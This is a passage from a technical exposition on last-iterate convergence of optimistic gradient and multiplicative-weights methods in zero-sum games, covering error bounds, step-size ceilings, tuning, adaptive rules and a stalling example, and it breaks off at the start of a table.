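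the largest value of F(z)·(z − z′)/‖z − z′‖ over all valid pairs z′.

In a matrix game, F(z)·(z − z′) equals xᵀAy′ − x′ᵀAy, the total that the players could gain if each switched to its part of z′ while the other's strategy stayed fixed. The slope at z is the largest such gain per unit of distance from z to z′. With η ≤ 1/(8L), the squared lengths of the two moves in a round of OGDA add up to at least (32/81)·η² times the squared slope at the new base point, so both moves can be short only where the slope is small.

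The remaining question is whether the slope can be small far from equilibrium. Wei and colleagues call their condition on this saddle-point metric subregularity. It requires constants C > 0 and β ≥ 0 such that

slope at z ≥ C·d^(1+β),

where d is the distance from z to the nearest equilibrium. Bounds of this kind, in which some measure of error controls the distance to the solution, are known as error bounds. If β = 0, the moves are at least proportional to the distance, so the potential loses a fixed fraction of itself per step. The resulting theorem is

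d_t² ≤ 64·d_1²·(1 + C₅)^(−t), with C₅ = min(16η²C²/81, ½),

where d_t is the distance from the played pair at step t and d_1 is the distance from the first base point. If β > 0, the guarantee weakens to d_t² of order t^(−1/β).

Matrix games satisfy the condition with β = 0, however many equilibria they have. The duality gap is the largest of finitely many linear functions, so its graph consists of flat pieces. Because the strategy set also has flat faces and the gap is zero exactly at the equilibria, the gap grows with distance from them at no less than some fixed rate c, so it is at least c·d. Any two strategy pairs are at most 2 apart, so the slope is at least half the gap. The same reasoning works for any bilinear game on polytopes, which are sets with finitely many corners and flat faces. Wei and colleagues credit Gilpin, Peña and Sandholm (2008) with a simpler proof of this error bound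 than their own.

The constants in the theorem are loose. For matching pennies, L = 2 and C = √2, so at η = 1/16 the theorem guarantees that the squared distance shrinks by 0.15% per step. At that rate, reducing the distance tenfold takes about 3,000 steps, not counting the factor of 64, whereas the exact calculation for the same step size gave 288. The upper limit on the step size is also loose. Wei and colleagues remark that their proof for OGDA works for any η below 1/(2L) and that they chose 1/(8L) to match their result for OMWU.

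### Why curved strategy sets are slower

The linear rate depends on the players' strategy sets having flat faces. Wei and colleagues show this with the payoff x₂y₁ − x₁y₂, where each player chooses a point (a, b) with 0 ≤ a ≤ ½, b ≤ ¼ and b ≥ a². The set's lower boundary is a parabola, and both players choose (0, 0) at equilibrium.

A positive second coordinate raises a player's loss when the opponent's first coordinate is positive, so both players move down to the parabola, at (a, a²) and (c, c²). At distance d from the equilibrium, the gradients have length about d, but they are nearly perpendicular to the boundary. Along the parabola, the x-player's loss changes at the rate c(2a − c), which is only of order d². A step therefore covers a distance of about ηd², compared with about ηd on a polytope. When each step reduces d by a multiple of d², d decreases like 1/t.

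Wei and colleagues proved that in this game d² cannot fall faster than 1/t². Their condition holds with β = 3, which guarantees that d² falls at least as fast as t^(−1/3). OGDA again converged sublinearly when they replaced a² with a⁴, a⁶ or a⁸.

A curved payoff can have the same effect on an ordinary strategy set. For two players with two actions each and the payoff x₁^(2n) − x₁y₁ − y₁^(2n), the condition holds with β = 2n − 2 for n > 2, and OGDA again converged sublinearly in simulations. But β is 0 if the payoff is strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y, meaning that it curves at least as much as some quadratic everywhere.

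### How bad the constant can be

For matrix games, the only uncertainty is C, which depends on the payoff matrix and can be extremely small. Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022) point out in *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm* that the number of steps before the linear rate becomes useful may be exponential in the number of actions.

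Such games may be rare. *Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games without the Condition Number* (Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2024) gives a smoothed analysis, in which a little random noise is added to every payoff of an arbitrary game. It proves that OGDA then typically reaches a duality gap of ε in a number of steps polynomial in the numbers of actions, log(1/ε) and the inverse of the noise level. The very small constants therefore occur in finely balanced matrices, and a small random change to the payoffs usually removes them. A matrix written by hand, with exact ties and repeated entries, has no such noise, so its constant may still be very small.

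### A uniform rate for OGDA

A rate that holds for all games can't depend on C. The potential gives a simple rate of this kind. It implies that the squared moves have a finite sum, so in at least one of the first T rounds the moves are at most of order 1/√T. Small moves mean a small slope, which means a small duality gap. Wei and colleagues turn this into a bound of order D/(η√T) on the mean duality gap over the first T rounds, where D is the diameter of the strategy set.

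Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* using only regret. The players' combined regret is T times a duality gap, so it can't be negative. The moves therefore can't stay large for long, because that would make Syrgkanis and colleagues' upper bound on the regret negative. For two OMWU players with n actions each, payoffs between −1 and 1, a uniform start and η ≤ ¼, the squared moves add up to at most 16 ln n, however long the game lasts. The argument also works when the players use different optimistic methods. If the regularizer is smooth, as squared length is, at least one of the first O(1/ε²) strategy pairs is an ε-equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain more than ε by deviating.

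These guarantees are for the best iterate. Extending them to the last iterate requires a measure of error that never increases. The duality gap can increase, as it did in the first step of the hand calculation for matching pennies, where it rose from 0.20 to 0.30. Cai and colleagues found that another standard measure, the natural residual, also sometimes increases, even in simple bilinear games. They instead use what they call the tangent residual, which is the length of −F(z) after removing whatever part pushes against the constraints at z. It is another form of the slope used in the previous sections. In a matrix game, the duality gap is at most twice the tangent residual.

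Cai and colleagues proved that the tangent residual never rises under extragradient. They could not prove this for OGDA, but they showed that a slightly modified version of the residual falls steadily. They found the modification through a computer search over candidate formulas, testing whether a polynomial is a sum of squares. The same technique produced their first proof for extragradient, which relied on an identity between polynomials of degree 8 in 27 variables. These results imply that the last iterate of both methods has a duality gap of order 1/√T on any closed convex strategy set.

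Gorbunov, Taylor and Gidel (2022), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Gradient Method for Monotone Variational Inequalities*, obtained the same rate for OGDA independently, also with a computer's help. They wrote the search for the worst possible problem after N steps as an optimisation problem, solved a relaxed version numerically for several N, and saw the squared length of F fall like 1/N. These numbers then guided them to a potential that they could verify by hand. Their theorem has explicit constants. With η = 1/(4L),

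gap after T steps ≤ 32√3·L·H²/√(3T + 32), where H² = 3‖z_0 − z\*‖² + ‖F(z_0)‖²/(30L²).

Their gap is the duality gap with one restriction: the deviations must stay within a certain distance of the equilibrium. For players without constraints and η = 1/(3L), they have the simpler bound

‖F‖² ≤ 123·L²·‖z_0 − z\*‖²/(T + 32).

For matching pennies without constraints, this bound guarantees that the length of F falls tenfold after 12,268 steps, though it actually takes about 34.

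*Tight Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for No-Regret Learning in Multi-Player Games* (Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis, 2020) proves a lower bound of order 1/√T for a family of methods that includes OGDA and extragradient, so the exponent can't be improved for these methods. Cai and colleagues note that their upper bound matches this lower bound in its dependence on T, L and the distance from the starting point to the solution.

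The rotation model shows how such a bound can coexist with a linear rate in every game. If we multiply the payoffs of matching pennies by c and run OGDA with η = ⅛, then α = c/4, and T steps multiply the distance from equilibrium by about e^(−α²T/2). This factor is 0.61 when c = 4/√T. For T = 10,000, that means payoffs of ±0.04, and from a starting pair with a = 0.4 and b = 0 the duality gap after 10,000 steps is still at least 0.019. A million steps of the same game would reduce the distance by a factor of e^50, but with payoffs of ±0.004 a million steps would again leave about 0.61 of the starting distance. Each game converges linearly, but for a given T there is a game whose gap after T steps is still about 2/√T.

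At η = 1/(4L) both guarantees apply to the same run, so the error is always below the smaller of the two bounds. The smaller bound is typically the uniform one early on and the linear one later. Gorbunov and colleagues count having both guarantees as an advantage over methods with a faster uniform rate, which need tuning to the kind of problem.

### OMWU with a unique equilibrium

For OMWU, the KL divergence replaces squared distance in the potential. Each probability moves in proportion to its own size, which complicates the proofs. If the probability of an action in the equilibrium's support has fallen to 10⁻³⁰, doubling it barely changes the strategy. The proofs therefore need a lower bound on the probabilities of such actions.

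The potential supplies an answer. Suppose that both players start from the uniform distribution, with n and m actions. As long as the KL divergence never exceeds its starting value, an action with equilibrium probability p\* always keeps a probability of at least

(nm)^(−1/p\*).

This floor is 1/16 for matching pennies and 10⁻⁴⁰ for a two-player game with ten actions each and an action that has probability 5% at equilibrium.

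Daskalakis and Panageas gave the first convergence proof for OMWU in matrix games. The proof assumes a unique equilibrium and has two phases. In the first, the KL divergence falls by at least a constant multiple of η³ per step, until every action either has probability of order η^(1/3) or less, or has an expected payoff within about η^(1/3) of the current average. A pair of strategies can meet this condition without being close to equilibrium. For example, every pair of pure strategies meets it, because all other actions have probability zero. To exclude such cases, the proof requires η^(1/3) to be below the lower bound on the probabilities. In the ten-action example, η would have to be less than 10⁻¹²⁰.

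In the second phase, the pair is close enough to the equilibrium for a linear approximation. The probability of an action that the equilibrium doesn't use shrinks by a factor of e^(−η·margin) per step, where the margin is how much worse the action's payoff is than the value of the game. For the other actions, the calculation gives the rotation model's formula for |λ|², which is less than 1 at small step sizes. The two phases may need different step sizes, so the theorem does not cover a single run with one fixed η. It also gives no convergence rate. In practice, much larger steps work. In an experiment with 50 actions per player and η = 0.01, Daskalakis and Panageas brought the distance to equilibrium below 0.01.

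Wei and colleagues removed the tiny step size. For payoffs between −1 and 1 and a unique equilibrium, they proved linear convergence for any η ≤ ⅛. Their potential is

Θ_t = KL(z\*, ẑ_t) + (1/16)·KL(ẑ_t, z_{t−1}),

where KL(z, w) is the divergence of z from w, and it falls at each step by at least 15/16 of

KL(ẑ_{t+1}, z_t) + KL(z_t, ẑ_t),

which measures the moves. As with OGDA, the proof has to show that the moves are large whenever the pair is far from equilibrium. It does so in two stages.

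- Anywhere in the game, the moves are at least η²C₁ times the square of the KL divergence from equilibrium. This makes the divergence fall at least as fast as a multiple of 1/t.
- Once the pair is close to equilibrium, the moves are at least η²C₂ times the divergence itself, and from then on convergence is linear.

The first bound contains a square because, far from equilibrium, the available inequalities bound the moves from below by the squared distance but the divergence from above by a multiple of the distance. Near equilibrium, the two quantities are of the same order. For an action that the equilibrium uses, both behave like the squared error in its probability. For an unused action, both are proportional to its remaining probability, because this probability shrinks by a nearly constant factor per step.

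The exponentially small number is still present, because C₁ is proportional to the fourth power of the floor on the probabilities, which in the ten-action example is 10⁻¹⁶⁰. Wei and colleagues moved the problem from the step size to the rate, where it does less harm. A user can now run OMWU at a sensible step size and see what happens, although the guarantee on the number of steps is useless for such a game. Lower bounds and a sharper analysis from 2026 bear on how much of this slowness is real and how much is an artefact of the proof.

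Uniqueness guarantees that the constants are positive. If the equilibrium is unique, every unused action is worse than the used ones by some positive margin, and any departure from the equilibrium gives the opponent a gain proportional to its size. With several equilibria, a player can move from one to another without giving the opponent any gain, and these constants become zero. Wei and colleagues suspected that OMWU still converges linearly in this case. They tested a 5×5 game in which the y-player has a continuum of equilibrium strategies, and both OMWU and OGDA approached the equilibrium set at a linear rate.

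### OMWU without uniqueness

Lei, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020) proved in *Last iterate convergence in no-regret learning* that, for general convex-concave payoffs, OMWU with a small step size converges if the payoff is twice differentiable, every action that the equilibrium leaves out is strictly worse than those it uses, and the players start close enough to the equilibrium. The proof examines the linear approximation at the equilibrium, as Daskalakis and Panageas had done. In their experiments, OMWU also converged from random starting points, but they left global convergence as an open question.

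In June 2026, Orabona proved that OMWU on probability simplexes converges to an equilibrium for every L-smooth convex-concave payoff, with any step size η < 1/(3L) and from any starting point that gives every action positive probability. The theorem does not require the equilibrium to be unique or unused actions to be strictly worse, but it gives no convergence rate.

The upper bound on the step size is the same as Popov's because most of the proof is the same. The first five steps carry over with KL divergences in place of squared distances, so the moves still shrink to zero and the divergence from each equilibrium still converges. The sixth step, which takes the limit of the update at z̄, fails if z̄ gives some action probability zero. The derivative of the entropy term x ln x is ln x + 1, which tends to minus infinity as x approaches zero, so the limit does not exist.

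The gap concerns actions whose probability tends to zero. If an action's probability tends to a positive number, the ratio of its new probability to its old one tends to one, so in the limit all the actions in use have the same expected payoff. If the probability tends to zero, the ratio need not tend to one. An action could double its probability at every step, starting from 10⁻¹⁰⁰, while the strategy as a whole appears to stand still. The limit z̄ might then give probability zero to an action that is better than the ones in use, and such a z̄ is not an equilibrium. Semenov (2017) published an extension of Popov's proof to general regularizers, but Orabona points out that it contains a mistake at this point and holds only for regularizers that are differentiable on the whole strategy set.

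The new part of the proof rules out such neglected actions. Suppose z̄ has some, and let r(z) be the total probability that a pair z assigns to them.

1. Near z̄, a neglected action has a clearly better payoff than the average, so its probability grows by at least a fixed factor ρ > 1 per step.
2. This growth makes the trial move, measured in KL divergence, at least a constant times r(z_t). The moves have a finite sum, so the values of r(z_t) during all visits to the neighbourhood of z̄ have a finite sum too.
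3. In the smaller game without the neglected actions, z̄ is an equilibrium. The full game differs from it near z̄ only through the probability r, so F(z)·(z − z̄) is at least −C·r(z) for some constant C. The divergence of z̄ from the current pair can therefore increase only by a multiple of r(z_t), plus a multiple of the last move.
4. Both of these have finite sums. After a late enough visit to z̄, the total of all future increases is too small for the pair ever to leave the neighbourhood.
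5. But a pair that stays near z̄ for ever lets the neglected actions grow by the factor ρ at every step. Their probability would eventually exceed one half, which contradicts staying near z̄.

Hence z̄ has no neglected actions and is an equilibrium, and Popov's last step completes the proof.

Orabona had worked on the problem on and off since 2022 but always got stuck on these actions. ChatGPT 5.5 suggested the strategy above in several attempts, but neither its "Thinking" nor its "Pro" version could turn it into a proof. Orabona then wrote down everything already known about the problem and gave the document to the Pro version, which completed the argument. The document included the one-step inequality for comparison points that are not equilibria, and the third step depends on this inequality. Researchers seldom use it because it includes a term they usually cannot control, but the proof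 controls that term through r.

*Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) gives the most general proof of linear rates without assuming a unique equilibrium. It applies to optimistic FTRL, including OMWU, in a class of multiplayer games that contains every two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that gives every action positive probability.

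### The step-size ceilings side by side

In a matrix game, L is the largest singular value of A for OGDA and the largest absolute entry of A for OMWU, where the size of a change in strategy is the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Orabona's theorem therefore allows any η below ⅓ when payoffs lie between −1 and 1, whatever the number of actions, while the upper limit on η for OGDA can shrink as the matrix grows. In the table, "none" under rate means that the theorem proves convergence but gives no rate.

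| Method and source | Assumptions | Step size | Rate of the last iterate | Measure of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGDA, Popov | smooth convex-concave, closed convex sets | η < 1/(3L) | none | distance to an equilibrium |
| OGDA, Wei and colleagues | bilinear game on polytopes | η ≤ 1/(8L); the proof allows η < 1/(2L) | linear, game-dependent | distance to the nearest equilibrium |
| OGDA, Gorbunov and colleagues | smooth convex-concave, closed convex sets | η = 1/(4L) | 1/√T, uniform | gap |
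| OGDA, Cai and colleagues | smooth convex-concave, closed convex sets | constant | 1/√T, uniform | gap, tangent residual |
| OMWU, Daskalakis and Panageas | matrix game, unique equilibrium | exponentially small, may change between phases | none | distance to the equilibrium |
| OMWU, Wei and colleagues | matrix game, payoffs within ±1, unique equilibrium | η ≤ 1/8 | linear, game-dependent | KL divergence |
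| OMWU, Lei and colleagues | convex-concave, unused actions strictly worse, start near the equilibrium | small enough | none | distance to the equilibrium |
| OMWU, Orabona | smooth convex-concave on simplexes | η < 1/(3L) | none | KL divergence |
| Optimistic FTRL, Lazarsfeld and colleagues | harmonic game, mild regularity condition | small constant | linear, game-dependent | divergence of the regularizer (KL for OMWU) |

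## Choosing a step size in a matrix game

The ceilings in the table hold for every game, including the worst ones, so a larger step size works in most games. Halving a small η quadruples the number of steps, so a step size five times below the usable limit can take 25 times as many. It is therefore useful to start at a ceiling and raise η while watching the duality gap.

### A tuning procedure

The updates depend on η and the payoffs only through their product, so doubling every payoff and halving η gives the same run. A step size is therefore meaningful only relative to the scale of the payoffs, and the procedure fixes that scale first.

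1. Subtract the midpoint between the largest and smallest payoff from every entry of A. Adding one number to all payoffs changes neither update, because the projection and the division by the total both cancel it. A game with payoffs between 100 and 102 becomes a game with payoffs between −1 and 1.
2. Compute L. For OMWU it is now the largest absolute entry. For OGDA it is the spectral norm, another name for the largest singular value, which power iteration finds: take a random vector v of length one, replace it with AᵀAv, rescale it to length one and repeat. The length of Av approaches L from below, so add about 5% to the result.
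3. Divide the payoffs by L.
4. Start at η = 0.3. This is just under the limit of ⅓ in the theorems of Popov and Orabona, so it is safe for both methods however many equilibria the game has.
5. Run for a window of several hundred steps and record the largest duality gap in it. If this is lower than in the previous window, save the current pair and raise η, by a quarter for OGDA or by half for OMWU.
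6. If the largest gap stops falling and starts to oscillate or grow, go back to the last saved pair, cut η by a third and leave it there.

Rescaling the payoffs doesn't change the equilibrium, so the final strategies need no conversion. Multiplying the duality gap by L converts it to the original units.

Each round of power iteration takes about as much computation as one step of OGDA, so fifty rounds add little to a long run. The square root of the largest row sum times the largest column sum, both taken over absolute values, gives an upper bound on the norm without iteration. For rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of ±1, this bound is 2 and the true norm is √3. OGDA users can also subtract the mean from v and from each product during power iteration. This gives the norm of the matrix with its row and column means removed, which is never larger than L. The OGDA theorems hold with this number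 too, since changes in a strategy sum to zero and the mean of a gradient doesn't affect the projection.

The fifth step compares the largest gap in each window because the gap of a converging run rises and falls as the pair rotates. In a direction with α = 0.05, one rotation takes about 125 iterations, and a comparison of two single iterations could show the gap either growing or shrinking.

If a program stores OMWU as a running sum of gradients G, its strategy is proportional to e^(−ηG), so changing η immediately changes the strategy as if every past step had used the new value. The program should instead sum each gradient multiplied by the η used at that step.

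### What goes wrong on each side

When the step size is too small, the gap falls smoothly but slowly, so nothing looks wrong with the run. Doubling η and comparing the slopes can detect this. If the gap now falls about four times as fast, the step size is still well below the limit.

Without constraints, a step size that is too large is easy to recognise because the error keeps growing. In a matrix game, the boundary stops this growth, and the strategies may settle into a cycle. In *Adaptive Learning in Continuous Games*, Hsieh, Antonakopoulos and Mertikopoulos (2021) give an example with payoff θφ, where each player picks a number between −4 and 8 and the equilibrium is (0, 0). With η = 0.7, above this game's limit of 1/√3, the players' choices never approach the equilibrium. The running average of these choices converges to the wrong point, and the players' regret grows linearly.

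So an average that has stopped moving is not evidence of success. The duality gap of either the current pair or the average shows the failure.

OMWU can stall for a long time at a safe step size and then resume converging, so a flat gap does not always mean that η is too large. An oscillating or growing gap is a better reason to reduce η.

### The slowest direction sets the pace

Suppose the smallest singular value of the matrix is a tenth of the largest, and OGDA runs with ησ_max = 0.5. Reducing the error tenfold then takes about 7 steps in the fastest direction and 1,835 in the slowest, according to the eigenvalue table.

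Tuning η hardly helps. De Montbrun and Renault derived the best step size as a function of the ratio between the two singular values, and it always lies between 0.5/σ_max and 0.577/σ_max. For a ratio of ten, the best value is ησ_max = 0.5767, and the slow direction then takes about 1,378 steps to reduce the error tenfold, a quarter fewer than before. Raising η by another 0.11% makes the run diverge.

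For larger ratios κ = σ_max/σ_min, the best rate that Zhang and Yu found is about 13.8κ² steps per tenfold gain, compared with 18.4κ² at ησ_max = 0.5. The latter therefore takes at most about a third more steps, and the step size could still be 15% larger before the method diverged. For OGDA, ησ_max = 0.5 is a good target unless there is a clear reason to use a larger step.

A larger step size can still help, because the relevant singular values are those of the submatrix of actions that the equilibrium uses. Removing the other rows and columns can lower σ_max but never raise it, so the true limit on the rescaled matrix may be above 0.577. The trial increases in the procedure find this limit even though the user doesn't know in advance which actions the equilibrium uses. If the run is still slow near its limit, the cause is κ, and no fixed η will make it fast.

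### Two experiments that seem to disagree

Wei and colleagues tested both methods on a 32×32 matrix, drawing each entry uniformly from −1 to 1 and rescaling the matrix to a spectral norm of 1. As the reference equilibrium, they used the last iterate of a much longer OGDA run, and they checked that OMWU converged to the same point. On a logarithmic plot, every converging run eventually became a straight line, usually steeper for larger η. OMWU diverged at η = 11 and above. OGDA generally converged faster. The results were similar whether they measured convergence by KL divergence, distance or duality gap.

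Lei and colleagues concluded instead that OMWU is the more robust method. They used square matrices with independent Gaussian entries and did not rescale them. With η = 1, OMWU reached an error of 10⁻⁵ at every size from 25 to 250 actions, taking more steps in larger games. When they varied the step size at 100 actions, OMWU converged at every value they tried, and faster at larger ones, while projected OGDA either diverged or made very little progress.

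Part of the disagreement comes from how the matrix is scaled. An n×n Gaussian matrix has a spectral norm of about 2√n, or 20 for 100 actions. A step size of 1 in that game corresponds to 20 on the scale that Wei and colleagues used, far above the step sizes at which OGDA converges. Scaling doesn't explain why OMWU converged at that step size, or why it converged at step sizes up to 11 on the rescaled matrix.

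### OMWU near an equilibrium

The answer comes from a linear approximation of OMWU, which Lei and colleagues also use in their convergence proof. The comparison of limits below is a direct calculation and does not appear in either paper.

Let p and q be the equilibrium strategies, restricted to the actions they use. OMWU changes the logarithms of the x-player's probabilities by −η times the forecast gradient. If the logarithms change by a small vector c, probability i changes by p_i times the difference between c_i and the average of c under p. In matrix form, this is H_p·c, where

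H_p = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

Write dx and dy for the deviations from p and q. Near the equilibrium, the updates become

dx_{t+1} = dx_t − η·H_p·A·(2dy_t − dy_{t−1})
dy_{t+1} = dy_t + η·H_q·Aᵀ·(2dx_t − dx_{t−1}).

Now substitute dx = H_p^{1/2}·u and dy = H_q^{1/2}·v. The equations for u and v are exactly those of OGDA without constraints, with the payoff matrix replaced by

M = H_p^{1/2}·A·H_q^{1/2}.

The eigenvalue table for OGDA therefore applies to OMWU, with α = ηs for each non-zero singular value s of M. When started near the equilibrium, OMWU converges to it if η < 1/(√3·s_max) and moves away from it if η is above that value. Actions strictly worse than the ones in use don't limit the step size, since their probabilities shrink by a factor of e^(−η·margin) at any step size. The eigenvalue relation printed by Lei and colleagues lacks a factor of 2. Their proof still holds, but a step-size limit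 derived from the printed relation would be half the correct one.

In matching pennies, the only non-zero singular value of M is 1, while the singular value that limits OGDA is 2. The step size must satisfy η < 0.577 for OMWU and η < 0.289 for OGDA. Near any equilibrium of this kind, the limit for OMWU is at least twice the limit for OGDA. This is because, for a vector c of length one, cᵀH_p·c is the variance of c_i when i is drawn from p, which is at most ½. Hence s_max is at most half the singular value that limits OGDA.

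The difference between the two limits grows with the number of actions. If each player uses k actions with equal probability, H_p only subtracts the mean and divides by k. All singular values therefore shrink by a factor of k, so the limit for OMWU is k times the limit for OGDA. In rock-paper-scissors, OGDA converges near the equilibrium up to η = ⅓ and OMWU up to η = 1.

This fits the observed limit of 11 in order of magnitude. On a matrix with norm 1, OGDA's limit is at least 0.577, and with 19 equally likely actions OMWU's would be about 11. The equilibrium of a random 32×32 game doesn't use its actions equally, so closer agreement would be a coincidence. After the rescaling, the largest entry of such a matrix is about 0.15, so Orabona's theorem covers step sizes up to roughly 2.2, about a fifth of the observed limit.

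The calculation also accounts for the results of Lei and colleagues. If the equilibrium of a Gaussian game uses k actions per player equally often, the relevant part of the matrix has a norm of about 2√k, which limits η to roughly 0.29/√k for OGDA and 0.29·√k for OMWU. For k = 50, these limits are 0.04 and 2. If the equilibrium uses about half the actions, then across the sizes they tested OMWU's limit rises from about 1 to 3, while OGDA's falls from about 0.08 to 0.03. A fixed η of 1 therefore works for OMWU at nearly every size but is always too large for OGDA. Relative to its own limit, OGDA is no more sensitive to η than OMWU, but its usable step sizes are much smaller and depend on the size of the game.

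### Why OGDA was faster after tuning

If all used actions are equally likely, the change from A to M divides every singular value by the same number, so κ stays the same and the two methods are equally fast near the equilibrium when each uses its best step size. Unequal probabilities can change κ. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue of H_p lies between the smallest and second-smallest probabilities in p, so a rarely used action can create a slow direction for OMWU that OGDA doesn't have.

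The following game shows the effect in isolation:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 1 | 0 | 0.35 |
| **Action 2** | 0 | 1 | 0.35 |
| **Action 3** | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.7 |

At equilibrium, both players use the actions with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The two relevant singular values are both 1 for OGDA, and 0.45 and 0.135 for OMWU, which gives OMWU a κ of 3.3. The next table gives the limits for this game and the two simpler ones, along with the long-run number of steps needed to reduce the error tenfold near the equilibrium.

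| Game | OGDA limit on η | OMWU limit on η | Steps at best η, OGDA | Steps at best η, OMWU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0.289 | 0.577 | 7 | 7 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.333 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| The 3×3 game above | 0.577 | 1.283 | 7 | 150 |

OMWU has the higher limit in the third game too, but it needs about twenty times as many steps. The equilibrium of a random 32×32 game is likely to contain several small probabilities, so one would expect OGDA to lead, as Wei and colleagues observed.

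The two groups also disagreed about a small game with a curved payoff, x₁² − y₁² + 2x₁y₁, in which each player has two actions and never uses the first at equilibrium. Lei and colleagues found that OMWU converged at every step size from 0.01 to 10. Wei and colleagues repeated the test, found OGDA faster, and suspected that Lei and colleagues had used another version of OGDA. One reason to expect OGDA to be faster is that the unused actions are exactly as good as the used ones at equilibrium, so the margin in e^(−η·margin) is zero. Once x₁ and y₁ are small, OMWU multiplies y₁ by about 1 − 2η(y₁ − x₁) per step, and y₁ eventually falls only as 1/(2ηt). OGDA subtracts a fixed fraction of y₁ per step and converges linearly.

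The analysis so far describes OMWU close to the equilibrium. Further away, H_p and H_q depend on the current strategies instead of p and q, and they are almost zero near the edge of the simplex. Lazarsfeld and colleagues run OMWU on two 2×2 games for 1,500 steps each at η = 0.2. It converges much more slowly when the equilibrium strategies are (0.9, 0.1) than when they are (0.5, 0.5). The eigenvalue of H_p is 2 · 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.18 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. If the matrices are otherwise of the same scale, this difference alone makes the final approach take nearly eight times as many steps. A larger η can compensate for this slower final approach, but it helps less with the time OMWU spends near the edge before it gets close to the equilibrium.

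### Step sizes that adapt during the run

The tuning procedure needs the payoff matrix, or at least its scale, and control over both players. Hsieh and colleagues designed a rule for players who have neither. Each player sets η_t = 1/λ_t, where

λ_t² = τ + the sum of ‖g_s − g_{s−1}‖² over all earlier rounds s,

and τ is any positive constant. The sum adds up the player's own forecast errors. If both players follow the rule in a zero-sum game, the errors have a finite sum and η settles at a positive value. Against a hostile opponent the errors continue, η falls like 1/√t, and the player's regret stays of order √T. A fixed step size gives no such protection, because regret can then grow linearly if the opponent turns hostile. Shrinking η like 1/√t from the start would also protect the player, but it would slow down convergence in games where nothing goes wrong.

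A shrinking step size creates a problem of its own. In the two-sequence form, every new gradient enters with less weight than the older ones, so early and poorly informed steps dominate. For regularizers with unbounded divergence, such as entropy, this can make regret grow faster than T. Hsieh and colleagues avoid it by giving all gradients the same weight. Their adaptive OMWU uses

x_{t,i} ∝ e^(−(G_{t−1} + g_{t−1})_i/λ_t),

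which rescales the entire sum whenever λ_t changes. They proved that the last iterate of this version converges to an equilibrium in every matrix game, with no assumption that the equilibrium is unique. For matrix games, this came five years before Orabona's theorem on fixed step sizes. Like that theorem, it gives no rate. In a test on a random 10×10 game, one player used the entropy regularizer and the other squared length, and the strategies converged.

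Despite its convenience, the rule can start with a step size that is far too large or too small, as matching pennies shows. With squared length as the regularizer and τ = 1, both players start with a step size close to 1, more than three times OGDA's limit of 0.289. Their strategies spiral outwards until the accumulated errors have raised λ² from 1 to about 12. With payoffs of ±0.01, the step size again starts near 1, but a useful value would be 25 or more. The rule can never raise η, so a tenfold reduction in error takes about 11,500 steps. The right τ therefore depends on the scale of the payoffs, which is the problem the rule was meant to remove. A user who can rescale the payoffs to L = 1 should set τ = 9, which starts the run at η = ⅓.

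Later rules remove τ. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2025) introduced AdOGD, an optimistic gradient method whose step size is essentially one over the square root of the accumulated squared forecast errors. Multiplying all payoffs by a constant leaves its strategies unchanged. The formula gives an infinite step size when there are no errors, so a player keeps its starting strategy until it receives a non-zero gradient. In matrix games, the average iterate has a gap of order 1/T and the best iterate has a gap of order 1/√T, but the constants depend on the game. OGDA with a fixed step size guarantees a gap of order 1/√T for its last iterate, with a uniform constant.

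AdOGD performs better in practice than its theory guarantees. Zhang and colleagues ran it on a 3×3 matrix game and several card and board games, and its last iterate appeared to converge linearly in all of them, which nobody has yet explained. They compared it with variants of regret matching but not with OGDA using a tuned fixed step. The results therefore show that an adaptive gradient method can compete with the best practical solvers, but not how it compares with careful tuning. Each AdOGD step also takes longer than a step of standard regret matching because it includes a projection.

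*Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito, 2026) removes the game-dependent constant for OMWU. Its method brings the average strategies to a duality gap of order (payoff range) · (ln m)/T, where m is the larger of the two players' numbers of actions, and does not need the payoff range in advance. Each player's step size depends on how much both players' gradients have changed, so the players have to share this information. The paper also gives a variant without communication. The guarantee applies only to the average strategies, not to the last iterate.

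These rules help little when one program runs both players on a known matrix, since it can compute L once and tune η by the duality gap. They are more useful when a player learns the payoffs only through play or when the opponent may stop cooperating. They also suit solvers that run a separate learner at every decision point of a large game, where payoffs can differ in scale between points and tuning each η by hand is infeasible.

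## Why optimistic multiplicative weights can stall

A step size that guarantees convergence can still leave OMWU far from equilibrium for a very long time, even in a game with two actions per player. Cai and colleagues showed this in 2024 with a family of games A_δ, where δ is a small positive number and the entries are what the row player pays:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | ½ + δ | ½ |
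| **Row 2** | 0 | 1 |

At equilibrium, the row player uses row 1 with probability 1/(1 + δ) and the column player uses column 1 with probability 1/(2(1 + δ)). For δ = 0.01, these are 0.990 and 0.495. The equilibrium is unique and gives every action positive probability, so the linear convergence rate of Wei and colleagues applies.

Optimistic multiplicative weights can stall because the column player can abandon column 1 quickly but return to it only slowly. Let x₁ and y₁ be the current probabilities of row 1 and column 1. Column 1's payoff exceeds column 2's by (1 + δ)x₁ − 1, which is −1 if the row player never uses row 1 but only δ if it always does. For the row player, the loss from row 1 is ½ − (1 + δ)y₁ lower than the loss from row 2, and this difference can be large in either direction.

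### The three stages of a run

OMWU adds η times the forecast payoff difference to each player's log-odds, ln(x₁/x₂) for the row player and ln(y₁/y₂) for the column player. Both start at zero. The run then goes through three stages, and the table gives rough figures for η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. These figures and the other step counts for this game below are estimates calculated from the update rule, not taken from the papers.

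| Step | Probability of row 2 | Probability of column 1 | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
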